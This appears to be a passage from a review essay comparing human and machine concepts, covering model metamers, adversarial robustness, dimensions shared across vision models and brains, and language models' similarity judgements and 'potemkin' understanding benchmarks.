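People saw the images briefly and chose one of 16 categories. In all ten standard models tested first, metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the end. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words, networks that learned without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture.

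These models date from 2023 or earlier, but they included the ones then ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score. Across 26 vision models, the researchers found no significant correlation between a model's brain scores and how recognisable its metamers were. The data for IT were reliable enough to reveal a correlation as high as 0.92, if one existed. Brain scores usually come from natural images, which may never reveal a model's extra invariances. For example, a model that responds identically to a dog and a certain pattern of noise can still predict the brain's response to every real dog.

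Natural test images can hide differences between models too. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training tasks. Because such models often make indistinguishable predictions about randomly chosen faces, the researchers added pairs of faces optimised to make the models disagree. 864 people judged how different the faces in each pair were. The networks that matched these judgements most reliably had been trained to identify faces, to classify objects, or to work out the physical causes of a face's appearance.

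Feather and colleagues note that passing the metamer test proves little, because a system that simply copied its input would pass. If a model fails, they conclude that its representation can't account for how people recognise things, although the brain may still contain that representation.

People might also have private invariances. Nobody can make a metamer for an individual brain the way they can for a model, because that would require reading all the brain's activity and calculating with it. If every system that recognises objects has private invariances, the results would not show a special gap between models and people. Feather and colleagues answer that several changes to training and design greatly reduced these invariances in models, so a system can recognise objects without having so many. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many such invariances people have.

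Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, tested human metamers more directly. They altered a natural image along directions taken from a network's features, adjusting the size of the change according to whether the participant could still see it. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to changes based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network matches people worse at the early stages, the opposite of what the recognition test suggests. The two tests measure different things, since a person may miss a change in fine texture that the network registers, and may easily notice a change that leaves the object recognisable.

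### Adversarial images

Unlike a metamer, which looks different to a person but produces the same response in the model, an adversarial image looks the same to a person but changes the model's classification. It is made by altering each pixel slightly in whichever direction most increases the model's error. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly.

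Subtle image changes can affect human recognition too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that used changes computed from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) made people worse at recognising objects, and Talbot and colleagues (2025) made them better. The difference between people and models is therefore partly one of degree. But adversarial training had already made these networks harder to fool, and the experiments don't show that people respond to the changes that fool an ordinary network.

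Adversarial training makes some networks much harder to fool. Tausani and colleagues tried to alter images so as to silence the units that signal particular categories in an adversarially trained ResNet50. They succeeded, but the changes were fairly large and altered meaningful parts of the picture instead of adding what looks like noise. Adversarial training also increases some of the other similarities discussed here. Gokce and Schrimpf found that a short period of it raised alignment, though along the same curves as before. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, it made metamers much more recognisable, while adding random noise of the same size during training did not.

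However, resistance to adversarial images doesn't guarantee human-like invariances. Among 25 adversarially trained models, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how well a model resisted attack and how recognisable its metamers were. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One was designed to avoid distortions when the network shrinks an image, and its metamers were much easier to recognise than the other's.

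Tausani and colleagues found a further limit by searching for images that kept a category unit active but differed as much as possible from a reference image at a chosen stage of the network. Differences at the pixel stage mostly changed brightness and contrast, while differences at middle and late stages mostly changed texture and pose. Twenty-five people then tried to match each image to one of 12 object categories. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, but this advantage shrank at deeper stages, where its images became harder to interpret and the ordinary network's became easier. Adversarial training seems to do more to improve which pixel changes a network ignores than which changes to objects it ignores.

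### Metamers for several models at once

Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on the other models. Like people, the other models usually failed to recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers. Across 219 layers from the vision models, the metamers that other models recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Many of the ways a model differed from people were therefore also ways it differed from other models.

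This suggests a way to remove the non-human part. Each model may ignore some changes that all the models ignore and others that only it ignores. An image that matches the original in several models at once can contain only the changes that they all ignore. If people ignore those changes too, the image should become recognisable again.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers using groups of three or four models. Their program adjusted the image for ten steps to match the first model, then ten for the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. With a group of four convolutional networks, even metamers matched at a late layer showed recognisable objects. Models not used to make the images classified these late-layer metamers correctly about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the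 researchers' earlier experiments.

About 25 other models scored these images, not human participants. Lukas and colleagues describe the images as recognisable to people, but they didn't test this. Feather and colleagues found that human and model recognition were correlated, which makes it likely that people would do well, but their metamers were made for one model at a time. The late layers were also only about 80% of the way through each network, whereas Feather and colleagues found the worst recognition at the very end.

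Another possible explanation is that matching four models fixes many more numbers than matching one, which leaves the image less freedom to differ from the original. Enough constraints of any kind would eventually reproduce the photograph. The results for transformers suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Four vision transformers also impose many constraints, but their joint late metamers looked neither natural nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other models often misclassified. Either transformers share invariances that other networks lack, or their metamers are harder to find.

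The invariances that convolutional networks share therefore appear to be more human-like than those specific to each network. An experiment with human judges, and with a single network matched at several layers as a control, would make this conclusion much firmer.

### The dimensions that models share with brains

The same question applies to representations of ordinary photographs. Each model's representation has some dimensions that other models share and some that they don't, and researchers can check which kind the brain has.

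Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, did this for more than 200,000 dimensions. They broke the activity of each layer into its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they carry. They then gave every dimension d two scores:

universality of d = median, over the other networks, of r(d, network)

brain similarity of d = mean, over eight people, of r(d, brain)

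Here r is the correlation between the dimension's actual values for new pictures and the values a linear map predicts from either another network's activity or a person's brain scans. An ordinary brain score predicts brain activity from the model, whereas this method predicts the model's dimensions, so any dimension that captures a feature the brain lacks will have a low r when predicted from brain scans.

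Most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and brain similarity, meaning they were specific to one network and absent from the brain scans. A small set scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 for networks of different designs, and 0.68 for networks trained on different tasks. Almost no dimensions were strongly brain-like but confined to a few networks.

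This is partly because high-variance components are easier to predict from anything, so they tend to score well on both measures. After allowing for each component's rank, Chen and Bonner found weaker but still significant correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. Untrained networks also shared dimensions with each other, because pictures have regularities that even random filters pick up. These shared dimensions were much less brain-like than those of trained networks and mostly reflected features such as broad gradients of light.

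In the second-to-last layer of trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures by subject, such as people, sports, animals and food. Their arrangement of the pictures correlated at 0.37 with an arrangement based on the meanings of human captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00. Hosseini and colleagues (2024), cited by Mahner and colleagues, also found that structure shared across models matches the human visual cortex better than structure specific to each model.

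Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked more closely at what the shared dimensions contain. They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and made a table S of how similar each model found every pair. They then approximated each table with 50 dimensions:

S ≈ W Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

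Each column of W is one dimension, and each row gives one picture's weights on all 50. Two pictures count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. Because no weight is negative, a dimension can only add to the similarity between two pictures, which tends to produce dimensions that people can interpret, such as "animals" or "food". For every two models, the researchers paired the dimensions one to one, measured how well each pair matched, and corrected for chance by shuffling the pictures.

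The dimensions' universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The top value is about 64% of the ceiling set by separate runs of the procedure on a single model. Volunteers then looked at the highest-weighted pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no interpretable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a shared kind of object or concept.

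Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted monkey IT activity (a correlation of 0.74) and human choices in an odd-one-out task (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted both better than the other half did. The two halves predicted human choices with 42% and 37% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%, so neither half alone came close to explaining what people chose.

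A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, because although these models share conceptual dimensions, the larger and more accurate ones don't share more of them. The training task did make some difference. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

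The shared dimensions are also only part of each model. Mahner and colleagues found that model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's own table of similarities as universal ones did. Chen and Bonner found that reducing a network to its five or ten most universal dimensions did not lower its RSA score with the brain. An RSA score can therefore depend on a few shared dimensions and leave much of the model's own arrangement of objects untested.

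Human visual systems share far more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that, after alignment, different people's brains share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, and that most of these dimensions carry little variance. Similarity in ten high-variance dimensions therefore covers only a small part of what human visual systems share, even if that part includes broad object categories.

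On the forum LessWrong, a post titled *universal dimensions of visual representation* calls Chen and Bonner's result "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. This result is stronger in one way than the agreement between image and language models, because some of the networks learned from images alone, without captions. But people still chose the photographs, and most of the networks in each comparison had learned from the same image collections. Researchers still dispute how far the universality extends, and proponents and critics debated it at CCN (2025), a conference on computational models of the mind and brain.

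In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on faces, places, single objects and complex scenes. The networks still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks of this kind and found that the one trained only on faces had about half the universality of those trained on varied objects. Learners with different experience seem to develop some of the same dimensions, but the number depends on what they have seen.

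## Human and model judgements of how similar things are

Psychologists have long mapped people's concepts by asking them which things are alike. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare the answers without matching the model's layers to brain scans.

In the THINGS odd-one-out task, people see photographs of three objects and pick the least similar one. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock. Some people might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, and others might pair it with the rock because both make good projectiles. Over many triplets, these choices reveal which properties people use to judge similarity.

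### From choices to a map

Zheng and colleagues gave each object a list of p numbers, none of them negative, and defined the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their lists:

S(i, j) = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₚxⱼₚ

Picking k as the odd one out is the same as pairing i with j, and the probability of that choice depends on all three similarities:

P(k is odd) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

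If a beetle and a bison have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to an abacus, people should pick the abacus as the odd one out about 79% of the time.

A program adjusts the numbers until the formula best fits the recorded choices. A penalty on large totals pushes most of the numbers to zero, so each object ends up with a limited set of properties. Trained on about 1.5 million choices, out of roughly a billion possible triplets, the program started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. The resulting map predicted 63.7% of new choices, against a noise ceiling of 67.3%. It also predicted people's judgements of how similar 48 further objects were to each other (a correlation of 0.90), after the researchers removed every triplet containing two of those objects from the training data.

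The full THINGS data now contain 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, and the standard map made from them has 66 dimensions. The program learned these dimensions without being given their meanings, but people can name most of them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels such as "food-related", "animal-related" and "weapon-related or danger-related", along with "red", "circular or round" and "long or thin". People evidently judge similarity by both what a thing is and what it looks like.

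### Concepts inferred from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tests whether models trained only to predict text arrange these objects as people do. A single word can be ambiguous ("bat" names two unrelated things), so the researchers used a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a definition and supplies the word. The prompt contains some examples, each a definition followed by an arrow and the right word, and ends with a new definition and an arrow. The researchers took the activity in the next-to-last layer at that final arrow as the model's representation of the concept.

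LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right word or a listed synonym for 79.5% of the objects after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers then added a false example that paired the definition being tested with a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. They conclude that the model infers each concept in relation to others, although the extra examples may simply have made it clearer that the task was to name things.

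The arrangement of the objects hardly depended on which examples the prompt contained. Its representational similarity to the arrangement produced with 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. Among 67 models, those that got more than 70% of the words right had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from one another. Models that resembled LLaMA3-70B more closely also did better on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83).

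As with the models of materials, this apparent convergence may arise simply because accurate models give the same answers and so look alike close to the output. The comparison with people's judgements avoids this problem.

One such comparison used SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not similar. LLaMA3-70B's similarity scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, a set of static word vectors.

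The other comparison used the THINGS choices and took the model's odd one out to be the object outside its most similar pair. LLaMA3-70B matched 52.4% of people's choices. Guessing would match 33.3%, and the noise ceiling was 67.7%, so the model closed about 56% of the gap between chance and the ceiling ((52.4 − 33.3) / (67.7 − 33.3)).

| Source of the similarities | Choices matched | Share of the gap closed |
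|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 43.5% | 30% |
| Vectors for separate word senses | 49.7% | 48% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4% | 56% |

Much simpler methods therefore achieve most of the 56%, although the sense vectors also draw on a dictionary database that people compiled. By the same calculation, the map that Zheng and colleagues fitted to people's choices closes about 89% of the gap. LLaMA3-70B was at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted nothing to the human choices, and the model worked from definitions while the people looked at photographs.

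The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. Training on pictures does not automatically solve this. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image model matched 43.7% of people's choices, and 49.9% after further training to arrange objects as brain scans do. Both figures are below LLaMA3-70B's, though the test triplets may not have been the same. The paper also reports that enlarging the image model DINOv2 about 14-fold raised its accuracy at recognising a kind of object from one example from 75% to 86%, but slightly lowered its accuracy at recognising a broader category, such as birds, from 54% to 53%. People's choices seem to depend mostly on what kind of thing an object is, which definitions convey well.

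Definitions also convey many facts about degree, such as how fast an animal is. When the researchers arranged objects along 52 such scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the weakest result was for clothing rated by age. A language model does not necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text, the researchers caution, so one has to ask it questions to find out how it uses its concepts.

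### Choices made by the models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested two early commercial models on the odd-one-out task. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names and dictionary descriptions of the objects, and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. Each model answered the same 4.7 million triplets as the human participants, and the researchers used Zheng and colleagues' method to make a 66-dimensional map from each set of answers.

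Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. This threshold is lenient, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. They tended to divide things more finely than people did. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks.

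Neither model had a dimension for red or black. On one triplet, the human choice depended on which objects were red, while ChatGPT-3.5's depended on which were protective. ChatGPT-3.5 had only text about each kind of object, not the particular photograph, so it often lacked information about the colour. This does not explain why Gemini had no such dimensions, since it had the same pictures as the people.

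Du and colleagues also report that the maps for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini predict each model's own choices, not people's, with 87% and 86% of the best possible accuracy. These percentages include the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. With chance subtracted, both are about 74%, compared with 91% for the human map, so a map of this kind fits the models' choices less well than it fits people's.

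In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested many more models on fewer objects. They used 128 objects from THINGS, and each of 77 open models made 35,000 choices about which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers made a map from each model's choices, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. The score was the share of variation in the human map that the fitted map accounted for.

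Larger models scored higher on average (a correlation of 0.45 with parameter count), but size was not a significant predictor after controlling for other features, such as layer width. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Training on images did not help, though few of the models had received it. The results were similar for 213 emotion words. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.4 scored below some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks, and FastText scored notably well.

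These results are evidence against the idea that more capable models arrange concepts in a more human way. A fairly mundane explanation for the effect of instruction tuning is that tuned models are better at answering the question they were asked. LLaMA3-70B had no such tuning, yet its internal representations contained much of the human arrangement. Tuning may therefore help models express an arrangement that they learned from predicting text.

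### Senses, movement and emotion

The missing colour dimensions are part of a wider pattern. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five measured how much they experience it by using a part of the body, such as the hands or mouth.

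People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual participants as closely as the participants agreed with each other.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sense nor movement (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model fell short of this human standard. The pattern remained after they controlled for how concrete each word was, so it did not depend on the more abstract words.

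GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and their advantage over GPT-3.5 and PaLM, respectively, was largest on the scales most closely tied to vision. A scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage and 26% of the variation in Gemini's. The models in each pair differ in many other ways that could also explain this pattern. GPT-4 nearly met the human standard on taste, where GPT-3.5 fell far short, even though taste has almost no link to vision in people's ratings.

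Later models do better when asked for such ratings directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models also came closer to people's ratings of 766 words, but the improvement was greater on some scales than on others.

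The result was very different when Chlapanis and colleagues let the models choose the properties. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "theory", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For each noun, the researchers compared how often people and models gave each type of answer.

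No model's pattern correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different groups, the highest correlation was 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably more humanlike. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the correlations hardly changed.

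The first list of words came from a German study, so translation may explain part of that gap. The ceilings also compare one group of people with another, and a single person would agree with the group much less closely. A model that falls short of the ceiling therefore differs from the average person, but not necessarily from every person. Still, the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when the question mentions emotion, but they seldom mention it otherwise.

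### One structure across tasks

Judging a model's concepts from one task assumes that another task would give the same answer. For people, this assumption has some support. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) made three maps of the same 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. One map used features that Belgians had listed in Dutch for each concept. Another used Americans' choices of which of two things was more like a third, and the last used Americans' ratings of the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

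The researchers measured how much of the variation in one map the other accounted for, and did the same for three maps made from GPT-3's answers.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

On some individual tasks, GPT-3's results were quite similar to people's. The map built from its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the corresponding human map, and the map built from its triplets accounted for 80%.

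Coherence across tasks is a stronger test than agreement on one, because a model can agree moderately with people on two tasks even if its answers on those tasks are unrelated. If a model's similarities correlate with the human ones at r in each of two tasks, the two sets of model similarities must correlate with each other at 2r² − 1 or more. This minimum is 0.62 at r = 0.9, but at r = 0.7 it is −0.02, so the two sets could be uncorrelated. Such a model would have two separate habits, each partly human, with no single concept behind them, and its success on one task would be a poor guide to its performance on a third.

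Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack a common core of concepts, since a transformer's representation of each word depends on the surrounding text, which changes with each new instruction. But GPT-3's incoherence came mainly from the pair ratings, so it may just have used the seven-point scale badly. The human agreement figures are probably inflated, because any two maps that separate tools from reptiles will agree fairly well.

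More recent work gives reasons to be careful about blaming the concepts. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 5,000 nouns using two tasks. In one, the model picked the two words out of 16 that were most related to a given noun. In the other, it produced five associations of its own. The similarities from the first task matched the model's internal representations much better than those from the second.

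Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data, though it could also be a sign of incoherence. When a model can answer with any word, two nouns rarely receive the same answers, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. Suresh and colleagues had reduced this problem by checking every listed feature against every concept, which raised the number of features recorded for GPT-3's 30 concepts from 786 to 7,845. Two tasks can therefore disagree because one of them measures similarity poorly. Neither Schiekiera and colleagues nor Du and colleagues ran the three-task comparison on newer models, so GPT-3's result may not hold for current ones.

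Current models' judgements about emotions can be more coherent than people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since revised to include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash) asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine 270 everyday situations, each with a named emotion. They rated every situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. In a separate task, they ranked the scales by how well each distinguished a given pair of emotions. The best model's rankings correlated at 0.55 with the differences in its own ratings, compared with 0.06 for people.

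The human figure is noisy because each rating was averaged over fewer than four people, although the paper reports that its main results hold after controlling for this. The models' greater coherence did not make them more like people. A program trying to identify the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.26 for people. People's experiences of guilt, for example, varied between situations and overlapped with other emotions, while each model gave much the same profile every time. A system that applies one stereotype of guilt in every task will be very coherent, so coherence is evidence of a shared human concept only if the structure that stays constant is also the one people have.

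## Language model failures that people who had the concept would not make

A *non-human failure* is an error, or a combination of right and wrong answers, that people who have the concept do not produce. A wrong answer alone doesn't qualify, because a person who understands haiku can still miscount the syllables in a poem. A high error rate doesn't qualify either, because everyone does badly on a hard enough test. To show that a failure is non-human, researchers need to know how people who have the concept answer the same questions under similar conditions. The metamer experiments had this evidence because people tried to recognise the same images as the models, but studies of language models often lack it.

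The failure also has to involve meaning. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" has trouble with spelling but may still have a good concept of a strawberry.

### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues give the most explicit account of such failures. Besides a single interpretation f and the correct one, f*, their framework has two sets: F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, and F_l contains all those that a language model might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings, S, for which the following holds:

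if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think that any three-line poem will do. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem, and only people with the right concept would reject it, so this single poem is a keystone. A real haiku and a three-line poem with three syllables per line also form a keystone, but only together, because the 5-8-5 group wrongly rejects the first and the three-line group wrongly accepts the second.

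A language model might reject the 5-8-5 poem for a reason that no person would have, such as that it mentions a toad. The model would pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Each string that the model then gets wrong is a potemkin. The paper concludes that exams designed for people are valid for language models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to also be in F_h. Otherwise, a high score shows only that the model would do well on more questions of the same kind.

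Strictly, the definition does not allow for slips, because mislabeling even one poem through inattention makes a person's f differ from f*. Any practical test must therefore allow some errors, and only data from people can show how many.

In the paper's ABAB example, GPT-4o got the last word of the third line of a short poem wrong. The word should have rhymed with "out", which ends the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". "Soft" shares a vowel with "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines, so the model may have matched the wrong pair. Mancoridis and colleagues say that this failure, combined with the model's correct explanation and correct verdict, is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". One example could be a slip, so they measured how often such combinations occur.

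### The benchmark

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. These were 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone task was for each model to define each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

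They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined. In the classification task, a model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. The literary examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training cutoff, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. In the generation task, the model had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship containing the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

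The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance performance. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models got 40% of the generation and editing questions wrong.

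The averages conceal large differences between subjects. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the lowest error rate for classification and by far the highest for generation, where two models failed on every game theory concept they had defined correctly. The generation prompts asked, for example, for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing). Producing such a table takes trial and error as well as an understanding of the concept, so an economics student answering without paper might fail too.

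The pattern is reversed for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of them, but misclassified examples about 31% of the time. The classification task asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, and answers were graded against the majority view of three psychologists. A person who knows exactly what catastrophizing means could still disagree with that majority about a particular post.

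The failures in literary classification are harder to explain away because the tasks involve no calculation and mostly have clear answers. But the tasks include several terms, such as synesis and anacoluthon, that few people could define, let alone apply.

A single definition may be too weak a keystone, since a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has used it a few times. So the researchers also tried keystones that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further questions correctly, and found that larger keystones helped only modestly. But this standard is demanding, because someone who answers 95% of questions correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

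### Models that reject their own answers

A model might fail because it has a consistent but mistaken concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5, or because it has no stable concept. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. In separate queries, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance.

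GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself about 30% of the time. The other seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.19. They included the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and scored 0.03, 0.04 and 0.16.

The researchers conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence and not just mistaken concepts. This fits GPT-4o and Claude much better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but got 39% of the generation questions and 52% of the editing questions wrong. R1 may have held consistent misconceptions. Or it may have had the concepts but failed to meet the extra conditions in the generation task, since the consistency test required only a plain example.

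A further, automatic test started with a question that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It was also told to write a subtly wrong answer to each question and grade that. The grade didn't match the answer's intended correctness in 31% of gradings, or 0.62 when again doubled. The paper presents this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, on the grounds that any mismatch reveals a mistake in either the answer or the grading. That isn't quite right, because a model told to write a subtly wrong answer may write a correct one. The test would then count a potemkin even though the model was right to accept the answer.

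One of the paper's own examples shows why data on people is needed to tell whether someone who had the concept would make the same mistake. Claude knew that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but marked this answer wrong. Many people who know what a second cousin is would want to draw a family tree before grading that answer, and some would grade it incorrectly.

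### People as a comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the benchmark. They addressed the possibility that people would fail the same tasks by giving selected examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make. The examples are persuasive, but they can't show that people would make fewer mistakes over the whole benchmark.

The framework also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without learning to apply them. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a sonnet and then misjudges one may be failing in a familiar human way. The post still counts the results as some evidence against the models and guesses that people would not fail 20 to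 30% of the time. (It gets to that range by halving all three rates, when only the classification rate needs it.)

The reverse also happens, when someone can use a concept but can't state it. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, mentions a five-year-old who speaks very competently but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. This suggests that defining a concept and using it are partly separate skills in people, which makes a gap between them less strange in a machine. It doesn't contradict the keystone assumption, which concerns people who can give the definition. Lupyan also reports an informal experiment in which GPT-5 and adults tried to write grammatical sentences that meant as little as possible. Human judges rated the two sets about equally meaningless.

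The largest gap between knowing something and using it appears in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that she will complain about it before opening the carton. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised the mental state in 99.4% of cases on the SimpleToM benchmark, but correctly predicted or judged the person's behaviour in only 27.5%. Across models, the gap on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points.

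A person would probably not answer the first kind of question almost perfectly and the second so badly, and in that respect the result looks less human than most of the potemkins. But the gap shrank to between −1 and 9 points on another benchmark, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at recognising. Changing the prompts also recovered part of the loss. A failure that depends this much on wording may have more to do with when a model uses its knowledge than with whether it has that knowledge.

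Researchers who also collect human errors sometimes find that they resemble the models' errors. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) drew on 651 errors by people and 2,138 by language models in reasoning tasks. The models made the various kinds of error in human-like proportions, but order effects, where the sequence of the items changes the answers, were weaker and less consistent in the models. The tasks did not test particular concepts, but the result is a reason not to call an error non-human just because it seems odd.

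### A guessing game with human players

Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, took their test from online games of the board game Concept that people had already played, so they had human data from the start. In Concept, one player conveys a word or phrase by marking clues from a fixed set of 118 and arranging them in a hierarchy. To convey the Eiffel Tower, a player might mark "building" as the main category and "metal" as a detail, then add "flag" with "blue", "white" and "red" beneath it. The other players have to see that the colours describe the flag and not the building.

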